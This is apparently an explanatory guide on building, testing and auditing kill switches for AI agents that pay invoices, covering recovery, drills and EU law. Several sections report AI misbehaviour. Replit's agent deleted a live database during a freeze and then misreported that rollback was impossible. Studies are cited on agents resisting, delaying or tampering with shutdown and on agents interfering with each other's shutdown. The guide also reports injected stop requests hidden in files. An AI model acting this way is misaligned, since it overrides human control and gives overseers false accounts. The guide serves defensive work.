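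Unlike a machine without power, which usually comes to rest where people can see it, an agent can leave behind orders and scheduled jobs that continue in other systems after it has lost all access. A model asked to finish its work may also call more tools, whereas a motor can't do anything new while it slows down, so the company should leave the controlled part of the stop to ordinary software. Engineers can calculate a machine's braking time, but a bank's reply may never arrive, so the software needs a fixed time limit after which it cuts off access anyway.

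### Stopping the work an agent has started

Lu proposes a method called coordinated shutdown for stopping the subagents, programs and scheduled jobs that an agent starts and that can outlast it. The environment records everything each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use, in a place the agents cannot modify. To stop the work, a shutdown controller uses this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on those instructions, the controller may have to stop their work too.

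Some jobs start because the agent has stopped. Suppose the invented agent has scheduled a job that releases all prepared payments if it receives no signal from the agent for 15 minutes. The job makes sense as protection against a crash, but a kill switch would also trigger it. Lu recommends disabling such jobs before stopping the agent. If the work has to continue, a trusted replacement should take over first.

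Looking for these jobs first in an emergency could be expensive, because the agent would keep making wrong payments in the meantime. If a job starts after 15 minutes of silence, the company can stop the agent at once and still have time to suspend the job. Ten seconds is too short for that, so the scheduler should mark every job that reacts to silence, and the stop command should automatically suspend the marked jobs before doing anything else.

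Lu's independent verifier then looks for anything that remains. It should not delay the stop, and the software that carried out the shutdown must not be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. The invented company could check the following.

| What might remain | Where to look | Evidence that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and subagents | Every machine in the agent registry, and the model gateway | No process or model request with the run's identifiers |
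| Scheduled jobs | The scheduler, and payments with a future date in the payment application | Every job suspended, and no new payment when the next one was due |
| Access | Each application the agent could reach | The application refuses a harmless test request with the agent's old credentials |
| Lasting changes | User permissions, mail-forwarding rules and the agent's saved instructions | No unexplained change since the run began |

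A nightly job has no running process during the day, so a check just after the stop can miss it. The verifier should check again after the time each job was next due to run.

Lu designed coordinated shutdown for environments where developers test AI systems, and does not report having tried it. It may be harder in a company, because the company's agents also use outside services that may offer no way to cancel a task. The shutdown also depends on complete records. Lu notes that if the records have gaps, it may have to interrupt unrelated work.

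### The order of work after a stop

1. Stop the agent and its delegated work, and verify that both have stopped.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the trace, the change log, the list of scheduled jobs and the queue of payment orders to storage that the agent cannot reach.
3. List the effects, starting from the changed records instead of the agent's report.
4. Separate complete work from partial work.
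5. Undo the wrong and partial effects, or compensate for them.
6. Restart the agent, or hand its work to people.

Administrators have to save the evidence before they make repairs, because a repair can destroy it. Replit is a platform on which an AI agent writes software. According to a description quoted in The Stack, its rollback function reverts the agent's conversation context along with the database. A user who restores the data could therefore lose part of the trace. Shutting down a machine also erases whatever the harness held only in memory, but administrators can take the machine off the network and copy its memory before they turn it off.

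The list of effects should cover more than duplicates. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, a rule that searched for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries, because it could not detect deletions or new incorrect changes.

To separate complete from partial payments, a clerk compares the ledger with the bank's records.

| Ledger | Bank | State of the payment | Next step |
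|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No order after the full waiting time | Not started | Leave it for the restart |
| Paid | Order executed | Complete | Compare it with the specification |
| Paid or "sending" | No order after the full waiting time | Partial | Reopen the invoice, or have a clerk pay it |
| Open or "sending" | Order executed | Partial | Mark the invoice as paid and add the bank's reference |
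| Any | Not yet known | Undecided | Block further payment of this invoice and check again later |

When the agent is stopped, orders that the payment application has already accepted may still be waiting to be carried out. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between services that check authority when they accept a request and services that check it when they carry the request out. If the invented company's application checks only on acceptance, revoking the agent's credentials does not stop the waiting orders, and a clerk has to cancel each one.

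Fixed rules like those in the table may work better than a model's own judgement. Zhu and colleagues had two language models finish interrupted tasks in simulated services, while software blocked unsafe actions. Given only the evidence, the models verifiably completed 9 of 58 tasks. They completed 30 when a planning program also recommended each next action. In a separate test without language models, three simpler programs each completed 28 of 37 tasks, as many as the planner. All of these programs had a list of every way the simulated services could behave, which a real company would not have.

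### Rollback, backups and compensation

A database can undo some interrupted work by itself. A program can group several changes into a transaction, which the database either completes as a whole or discards. If the program is stopped before the transaction is complete, the database undoes the partial changes (a rollback). The invented company could put the payment record and the invoice's new status into one transaction, so the ledger never contains one without the other. But the bank has its own database, so a rollback in the ledger does not reverse a payment the bank has already made.

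If the company has a backup, it can restore it to undo changes that are already final, but this also removes every correct change made since the backup. If the agent has worked for six hours since the last backup, restoring the whole ledger would erase the records of about 150 payments that the bank may already have received. The invoices would be open again, and a restarted agent would pay them twice. It is safer to restore the backup as a separate copy, compare it with the current ledger and correct only the damaged records.

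Work that spans several systems needs compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. One method for organising them is the saga, which *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) credits to Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987). A saga splits a long task into smaller transactions, each with an operation that can undo its effects (*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026). If a later step fails, the program runs these operations for the completed steps, usually in reverse order.

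Suppose the company stops the agent and finds that it paid €4,800 for an order the supplier had cancelled. The company asks for the money back, and the supplier refunds it three days later. A clerk then adds a reversing entry to the ledger. The balances are correct again, but the bank statement still shows both the payment and the refund, and the company was without the money for three days.

The agent had also emailed the supplier a payment notice, which the company can correct but not recall. Before the correction arrives, the supplier may assume the order has been reinstated and ship the goods, and the company would then have to arrange their return.

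Irreversible steps should therefore come last. *Atomix* (2026) presents a system that holds an agent's irreversible actions until no conflicting earlier work can still arrive. If the run ends early, the system discards the held actions and compensates for reversible ones where it can. In tests, it kept irreversible actions from taking effect too soon, provided they were classified correctly. The invented company could hold payment notices in an outbox until the bank confirms the payment. If the agent were stopped before then, a clerk could delete the unsent email.

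Compensation can go wrong like any other action. Zhu and colleagues point out that it needs its own permission and can have an unknown result. They also restrict undoing a step while a later one still depends on it. For example, a clerk shouldn't separate two merged supplier records while a payment to the merged record is on its way. When several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's changes may require coordinating with the others, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes.

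The company should write the compensating operation for each tool in advance and have software fill in the details from the payment record. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find those details, because the model can make them up. A company also can't assume an agent product can undo its actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

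### What an agent says about lost data

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, during a freeze meant to prevent such changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

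The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a July 19 post, quoted by the AI Incident Database, that this was wrong and "the rollback did work". He told Fortune that if he had known then what he now knew about AI, he would have challenged the agent's claim. If he had accepted the claim, he could have given up on data that still existed, or lost it for good by letting someone delete the old backups.

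An agent's claim that it has restored everything needs the same scrutiny. Someone other than the agent should ask the database's operator which backups exist, restore one to a separate database, and compare the number of records and their totals with figures from before the incident. Until these checks are finished, nobody should write to the damaged database or delete old backups.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the most useful change because it can prevent the deletion rather than reverse it.

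### Restarting the agent

A restarted agent needs a record of what happened before the stop. In Wang's tests, when a program lost the data in its memory, tasks recovered only if their state was also stored outside that program. But stored state can be out of date. As *ElephantAgent* (2026) points out, if a system crashes after a tool acts but before the system records the action, repeating the request can duplicate the effect.

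Starting a new run that reads the current records is therefore safer than resuming the old conversation. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models in web tasks where the user added, changed or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. An agent that resumes after a kill switch has stopped it could make the same mistake if clerks have paid some of its invoices in the meantime.

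Lu requires a checked configuration before a restart, and a review of any stored state that the agent will use again. Besides finding the cause and getting approval from the people with authority to restart the agent, the invented company could set these conditions:

- The verifier has found no remaining processes, jobs or access.
- Every interrupted payment is complete, reversed or on a list of invoices that the payment application refuses to pay.
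- A person has read the agent's saved instructions and removed any that are wrong or unexplained.
- The agent has new credentials, and the old ones no longer work.

On the first day, the gateway could limit the agent to 20 payments and a clerk could check them all. At five minutes each, the checks would take less than two hours.

### When a supplier withdraws the model

A company's agent can also stop because its model becomes unavailable, as when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That was 11:21 pm in much of the euro area. Anthropic's other models kept working.

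Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. For customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised to restore access as quickly as possible but gave no date. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few companies are likely to have come to depend on it. The case shows how suddenly a model can become unavailable, but offers little evidence of how disruptive it would be to lose one after years of use.

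If the hypothetical agent had run on Fable 5, the company would have had to handle about 2,400 invoices without it over 12 working days. If each invoice takes a clerk six minutes, each day's 200 invoices take 20 hours, the work of two and a half full-time clerks. With fewer clerks available, the company could first pay the invoices closest to their due dates.

To work by hand, the clerks need their own logins with permission to pay, a list of open invoices and due dates from the ledger, and the list of confirmed supplier accounts. They also need written instructions for the steps the agent normally performs, and some practice. Because a supplier's stop can interrupt a run at any point, they should sort the interrupted payments before making new ones.

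The other option is to switch models. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security recommends recording which critical processes use AI models, which providers they rely on, and what data and systems are connected to them. Gartner's *First Take* warns that an agent tied directly to one vendor's interface stops working when that vendor does. A local proxy, a program between the harness and the model provider, can send requests to another model instead.

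A proxy can only switch the connection to another model. That model may read invoices or use tools differently, so the company needs to test it on past invoices and planted errors before an emergency. The company also needs a contract with the second supplier and credentials for its service. In June 2026, another Anthropic model would have been the easiest replacement, but that would not help if all of Anthropic's models became unavailable. The proxy should not switch models mid-run, because the new model would have to continue a half-finished task.

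When a model becomes available again, a company should test it as if it were new, and keep using the replacement until the returning model passes. Fable 5, for example, returned with a stricter safety classifier, a program that blocks potentially harmful requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. An agent that edits code could therefore get answers from two different models during one task.

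## Testing a kill switch

Few organisations regularly test whether they can stop their AI systems. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026). ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) adds that 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could halt one within 60 minutes, according to ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), but even an hour would be far too slow for the payment fault in the earlier example.

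The 12% may be slightly low, because some respondents may not have known that their organisation had a tested process. The questions covered AI systems in general, not only agents. ISACA sells training and certificates in AI auditing, so it benefits from concern about these gaps, but vendors of security products have a more direct interest.

One such vendor, Kiteworks, sells data security software and surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology staff. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) says that 23% of organisations with AI in production have never tested their ability to terminate an agent. The other 77% have not necessarily tested it. Kiteworks found that 64% of all organisations have AI in production and at most 30% have a formal kill switch, so more than half of those with AI in production have no formal switch to test. Elsewhere, the report puts the share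 with a kill switch at 21%. ITPro says the remaining 79% lack a "tested" capability, but Kiteworks says they have no automated mechanism.

### What a drill should measure

A drill is a rehearsed stop. A tester makes the agent, or a program standing in for it, do something that justifies a stop. The tester then records what happens. The invented company should define failure beforehand, for example as any payment order submitted more than 10 seconds after the stop order. Otherwise, the people who built the switch might decide afterwards that a slow stop was good enough.

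| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Stop time | From the stop order to the last effect; the company reports the median and the longest time across all drills |
| Effects after the order | Number and value of the payments, edits and messages submitted after the stop order |
| Unrelated work stopped | Runs and jobs of other agents, programs or people that the stop interrupted |
| Time to restart | Time from the stop order until the agent works normally again |

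The company should take the time of the last effect from its systems of record, because the time when the agent's process ended can be misleading. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined the stop functions in agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build harnesses. It found that, in current releases, a tool's effect could occur after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. A process can also continue after the last effect. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), which presents a control system for agents on supercomputers, describes two agents whose processes kept running for 16 and 24 minutes after their replies because a command was still waiting for input.

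The invented agent normally makes one payment every 2.4 minutes, which is too infrequent for measuring a stop that takes seconds. If no payment is due in the 30 seconds after the stop order, a 30-second delay looks like an instant stop. The tester should therefore use a program that submits a test payment to a dummy supplier every second. The application checks each test payment and then discards it. The time of the last one that passes the check shows when the stop took effect, to within about a second.

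The tester also needs to compare the systems' clocks. If the payment application's clock is 20 seconds slow, a payment made 15 seconds after the stop order will appear in the log as five seconds before it.

### From single layers to the whole path

The tester first tests each layer alone, with the others left open, because a working tool gateway can hide the fact that revoking a credential has no effect. To test revocation, the tester disables a test agent's identity while the gateway still forwards its calls. The payment application must then reject the calls itself. The scheduler, the mail server and the other layers each need a similar test.

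These tests don't require a language model. *Stop Means Stop* used small programs that contained no model, because the stop functions belong to the framework. A script that keeps calling tools and ignores every message is a good substitute for the agent, since a kill switch has to work without the agent's cooperation. The later tests need real agents as well, because running them in the supercomputer study revealed six defects that no scripted job had exposed.

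Next, the tester checks the whole path from the alert to the last effect. The tester plants a fault without telling the staff on duty when it will happen, because otherwise they would be waiting for the alarm. The checker has to detect the fault, the alert has to reach someone, that person has to order the stop, and every layer has to act on the order. Perez gives the example of a pilot who continues an unstable landing approach even though the rules require abandoning it. A surprise drill can show whether staff would similarly fail to use a kill switch when the rules require it.

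Some planted faults should be slow. Perez also describes an assistant that drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies stopping it. The invented agent could make wrong payments at its normal rate, and the drill would show how many it makes before someone acts.

### The hard cases

A kill switch that works on an ordinary day may fail when something else is wrong, so the company should repeat the whole-path drill under those conditions.

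| Case | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Control service down | Switches off the service that answers permission checks, orders a stop, then switches the service back on | Payments end when cached permissions expire, and the agent remains stopped when the service returns |
| Cached permissions | Has the agent make a call just before the order, so the caches hold fresh permissions | The last payment comes no later than the longest cache time allows |
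| Heavy load | Has all 12 agents send as many requests as they can | The stop is as fast as on a quiet day |
| Delegated work | Has the agent start two subagents, a script on another machine and a job due in 20 minutes | None of them has an effect after the stop, even when the job is due |
| Usual responder absent | Removes the clerk who normally answers alerts from the duty list | A deputy stops the agent within the decision deadline |
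| Wrong agent named | Sends an alert that names one agent while another makes the wrong payments | Staff see that the payments continue and stop all three agents that can pay |

The supercomputer study tested the first case with 16 agents that held leases, which are permissions that expire after 10 seconds unless a coordinating service renews them. When the coordinators went down, all 16 agents paused within 7.9 seconds, and they resumed about 2 seconds after the coordinators restarted. Resuming automatically is convenient after an outage but would be dangerous after a stop order, so the invented company's control service must store stop orders where they survive a restart.

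In the same study, when 16 agents shared one graphics chip, replies could take minutes to begin, and in one run a 120-second limit aborted most of the agents' first turns. A stop order waiting in the same queue as the agents' requests could be equally late, so it needs its own route to each layer.

Agents that work together need to be tested together. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", which checks that a team of agents has lost access and stopped acting after an order to stop. It cites the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part although they were supposed to work separately. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed what they could do together.

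The last two cases test people and records more than software. In the first, which Perez describes, the person best placed to act in an emergency has none of the permissions needed for a stop. This could happen in the invented company if the deputy is on the duty list but nobody has set up the deputy's security key. In the other case, an alert names the wrong agent, and the tester should record how long the staff take to notice and how much harmless work they interrupt.

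### What to test in production and what needs a copy

The company needs to test the kill switch both in a copy of its systems with a simulated bank and in production. The copy allows dangerous tests, but its cache times, network rules or token lifetimes may differ from those of the real systems. Tests in production use the real settings, but a mistake there can cost money.

| Test | Where to run it |
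|---|---|
| Each layer refuses a test agent | Production, with an identity that can only submit orders for a dummy supplier |
| A planned stop of the invoice agent between two invoices | Production, on a quiet day |
| Alerts reach the people on duty, and their keys work | Production |
| Wrong payments, or a stop in the middle of a payment | Copy |
| Control service down, or heavy load | Copy first; then production at night, when no payments are due |
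| A stop of all 12 agents | Copy, after a discussion with the departments that depend on the agents |

Saul (2025) runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, he says that customers often improvise when they try to contain an AI incident and can do more damage than the attacker, for instance when killing an agent corrupts data that other systems use. He gives no figures. He recommends tabletop exercises, in which technical staff and business managers talk through an incident without touching any systems. This lets the managers say, before an incident, what losses each stop would cause and who may accept them.

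A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may revoke a key. It cannot show that the revocation works.

### One drill and what it reveals

The table shows a hypothetical whole-path drill in the copy. Every minute, the agent submits 12 wrong payments of €800 each, and a script it started on a second machine submits two more.

| Time | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The wrong payments begin | Tester's log |
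| 10:03:40 | The checker raises an alert | Checker's log |
| 10:05:10 | A clerk orders a stop | Control's log |
| 10:05:12 | The tool gateway starts refusing the agent's calls | Gateway's log |
| 10:05:18 | The agent's process ends, and the administrators' screen shows "stopped" | Host machine |
| 10:09:20 | The payment application accepts the script's last payment | Payment application |
| 11:27:10 | The agent works normally again | Payment application |

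The screen showed that the agent stopped in 8 seconds, but the payment application showed that it took 4 minutes 10 seconds and that the script made nine payments worth €7,200 after the order. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

Two faults together caused the delay. The network rule that should have forced all automated orders through the gateway did not cover the second machine, so the script could reach the payment application directly. The payment application had also stored the result of an earlier check that the agent's token was valid, and it relied on that result for several minutes. If either fault had been absent, the script would have lost access within seconds. Testing revocation by itself would have revealed the stored result, which is a good reason not to skip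 the single-layer tests.

The agent and the script made 51 wrong payments before the alert, 21 between the alert and the order, and 9 after the order, even though the last phase was the longest. That last number is low because the script was slow, so the counts don't establish that faster detection matters most. If the script had made 12 payments a minute, it would have made about 50 in the same time.

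The stop also suspended two of another agent's jobs, because they had no run identifier and the scheduler could not match them to an agent. The restart took 82 minutes. Clerks spent 55 of those minutes finding out which payments had reached the simulated bank, so a better list of interrupted payments would shorten the outage more than approving the restart faster.

### How many drills are enough

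Suppose the company repairs both faults and then completes 30 drills without a failure. This does not show that the switch always works. If each drill fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

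The switch could therefore still fail in almost one emergency in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the company needs n drills without a failure, where 0.99ⁿ is less than 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the company needs 299 drills.

| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
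| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If no drill fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the kill switch's failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of drills. One failure in 30 drills raises the limit to about 15%. To show a failure rate below 1% at the same confidence level, the company would need 473 drills with no more than one failure.

A company can't practically run 299 drills that involve clerks and managers, but a program can run 299 automated tests of one layer in about ten hours if each takes two minutes. The company can therefore establish a low failure rate for the gateway or the credentials, but its estimate for the whole path will remain much less certain.

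The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and have the same chance of failure. Thirty drills on one afternoon, with the same machine and clerk, are more like one drill repeated 30 times. If the switch fails only at the end of the month, when the scheduler is busy, 30 drills on a mid-month afternoon will all succeed. The company should spread its drills over different days, loads and people, and restart the count after a repair, since the earlier successes came from a different version of the switch.

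The company should report the longest stop time as well as the median. If 29 stops take 6 seconds and one takes 250, the median is 6 seconds. Even the longest measured time may not be the true worst case, because 30 drills have about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of including none of the slowest 5% of stops. The company should therefore compare the longest measured time with the limit implied by its cache times and token lifetimes.

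### How often to test

A kill switch can break without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it on a normal day. An administrator might change a network rule, for example, and leave a route around the gateway. Suppose such hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ (lambda) per year. The chance that the switch is broken at time t after a successful test is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval T between two tests gives the share of time during which the switch is unavailable:

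U = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT

If faults occur once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), a yearly test gives U = 1 − 0.393/0.5, or about 21%. A monthly test reduces λT to 0.5/12 = 0.0417 and gives a U of about 2%.

| Time between tests | Share of time the switch is unavailable |
|---|---|
| One year | 21% |
| Three months | 6% |
| One month | 2% |
| One week | 0.5% |

The formula assumes that nobody discovers a fault between tests, that each test reveals every fault, that repairs are immediate, and that neither tests nor repairs cause new faults. The rate of 0.5 is invented, and a company can replace it with its own once it has recorded the faults its tests find over a few years.

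The least realistic assumption is that tests reveal every fault. Suppose the monthly test misses one fault in ten, and a full drill every two years finds the rest. The switch is then unavailable about 6.6% of the time instead of 2%, mostly because of the faults the monthly test misses. Adding a missing case to the test would reduce this downtime, while testing weekly would barely help.

Backups reduce the risk, but less than one might expect. If the gateway and the revocation of credentials each develop faults independently, at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the company tests both on the same day each year, both are broken 5.8% of the time. Testing them six months apart reduces this to 3.9%, because when one has gone almost a year without a test, the other was tested about six months ago.

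Some changes require a test before the next scheduled one.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New tool, application or credential, or a different token lifetime or cache time | The layers it affects, then the whole path |
| New machine, network rule or vendor service | Every route to the payment application |
| New version of the harness or scheduler | Stops during a payment, and delegated work |
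| New model | The whole path with a real agent, because the model may start more subagents or scripts |
| Much more work, such as 1,000 invoices a day instead of 200 | Stops under heavy load |
| New people on duty, or new rules on who may order a stop | Alerts, security keys and the absent-responder case |
| Repair after a failed drill or a real emergency | The failed case first, then every other case |

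### Whether agents stop when asked

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obey requests to stop, which is a separate question from whether a kill switch works. The researchers added stop requests to recorded agent runs and observed how seven models responded. The runs came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents.

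The researchers used six requests to stop, including a plain instruction, a notice of a production emergency and a warning about a nearly exhausted budget. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the agent postponed the stop, refused it or proposed more work on the task. The main experiment had 63,000 tests. A smaller one, with 300 responses for each model on each benchmark, left out the signature check.

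| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2 without the signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

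Most models nearly always complied with a request to stop when they could verify it, but compliance rates varied with the setting and the wording. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain stop requests on SWE-chat, three times its average failure rate there.

A second model sorted the reasons agents gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason was that the request seemed suspicious (38.6% of non-compliant responses). On SWE-chat, it was that the task came first (25.8%). On SWE-bench Verified, agents gave no reason in 52.1% of non-compliant responses, and in 14.4% they said the work was nearly finished. Biyani and colleagues note that these stated reasons do not establish what caused the behaviour.

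Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a more serious kind of resistance. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, a 2026 journal paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, shows that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task, according to Biyani and colleagues. In ShutdownMod, by contrast, the agents could only respond to a request. The title of Palisade's paper suggests that the unfinished task causes the resistance, which fits some of the reasons in ShutdownMod.

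One objection to such studies is that the agent may have received conflicting instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a brief investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test environment introduced by Palisade. The model resisted shutdown, and its reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that complying with a shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. This is good evidence that ambiguous instructions explained that model's behaviour in that test, but it doesn't settle the question for other models.

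ShutdownMod partly supports the objection, because non-compliance was usually lower when agents could check who had sent the request. But 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed the signature. Those agents had no good reason to doubt the sender, though they may have been unsure whether the request outranked their task. A company should state in its agents' instructions that shutdown requests outrank the task.

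Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use averaged 0.81, close to SWE-chat, so the SWE-chat rates may be a better guide to normal work. This evidence is indirect because the models making the estimates were not the ones being tested.

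If an agent obeys every stop request, outsiders can stop it too. When the researchers hid a stop request in files and data that the agents read during a task, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Qwen never stopped. In the invented company, a supplier could halt payments by writing such a request on an invoice.

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on a website can stop a harmful agent that reads it. They call this an external kill switch, but it depends on the agent's cooperation. It worked only some of the time, and how often depended strongly on the model. Every version they tested also disrupted harmless agents. They made sure the agent received the text, so the results are an upper limit for real use.

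Agents may also interfere with each other's shutdown. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff tested 17 models and found such interference in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. The tests took place in controlled environments, so the figures do not predict how often this would happen in a company.

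None of these percentages is a failure rate for a kill switch that works without the model's cooperation. If the payment application refuses an agent's credentials, the payment fails whether or not the model agreed to stop. Even if a model complied in every test, that would not show that the company can revoke those credentials. In ShutdownMod, a response that counts as a stop does not prove that the process has ended permanently.

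Palisade's finding is a reason to give the agent no access to any part of the kill switch, and the study of 17 models is a reason not to let one agent control another's shutdown. The invented company can test both precautions by using each agent's credentials to try to change the switch's settings, cancel a stop order and restart a stopped agent, and confirming that every attempt fails.

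## Meeting legal and audit requirements

The EU's AI Act does not require a kill switch for an agent that only pays supplier invoices, and US bills on stopping AI systems mostly concern the developers of large models. But under the law that applies to any business, a company is answerable for what its agent does. In a 2024 Canadian case, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

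Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Law at the Speed of AI* and go further. They argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions and do irreversible harm, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. They rely mainly on Australian and English negligence cases that did not involve AI agents, so this is an argument about how courts should decide, not a settled rule. A court may soon consider a related question about developers, because California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

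### Which agents count as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate the model, reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A company doesn't take on these duties just by connecting such a model to its ledger.

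The act's rules on logs, human oversight and stopping apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates. The others have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, evaluating employees, assessing people's creditworthiness or setting prices for life and health insurance.

Matching invoices to orders and paying them is not on the list, so the hypothetical invoice agent is not high-risk. That could change if the company gave it other tasks. Scoring the accounts clerks on their speed and errors would be evaluating employees. Assessing the creditworthiness of sole traders could fall under the rule on credit, because a sole trader is a person, not a company.

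A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so an agent that ranks applicants by their predicted performance remains high-risk. A company that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk task like this can also become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

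Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, and many commercial guides still give that date. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. As of December 2026, a company has about a year to prepare an agent for an Annex III use, and about 20 months for one that is part of a regulated product.

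### Logs, oversight and the stop function

| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand it, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
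| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system; if its use may pose a risk, inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |

Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". An agent can halt without leaving its work in a safe state, for example if the stop leaves an invoice marked as paid although no money has left the company.

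Article 14 sets no maximum stop time and doesn't mention subagents, scripts or scheduled jobs, but it does require oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider whose agent can start other programs would therefore struggle to justify a stop button that ends only the agent's own process. This is an interpretation, and a court or regulator could set a different standard.

Article 12 has a similar gap. A log of the agent's tool calls could satisfy it and still record only "accepted" for a payment that a bank later returned. The article also doesn't expressly require that the agent be unable to edit its own log. A company that wants to know what its agent changed therefore needs independent evidence and tamper-evident records in addition to that log.

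Six months is also too short for some purposes. For example, a bank can recall a fraudulent payment within 13 months. If the invented company deleted its traces after six months, it could still ask for the money but might be unable to show how the fraud happened. It would do better to keep payment traces for at least 13 months, unless data protection law requires it to delete some personal details earlier.

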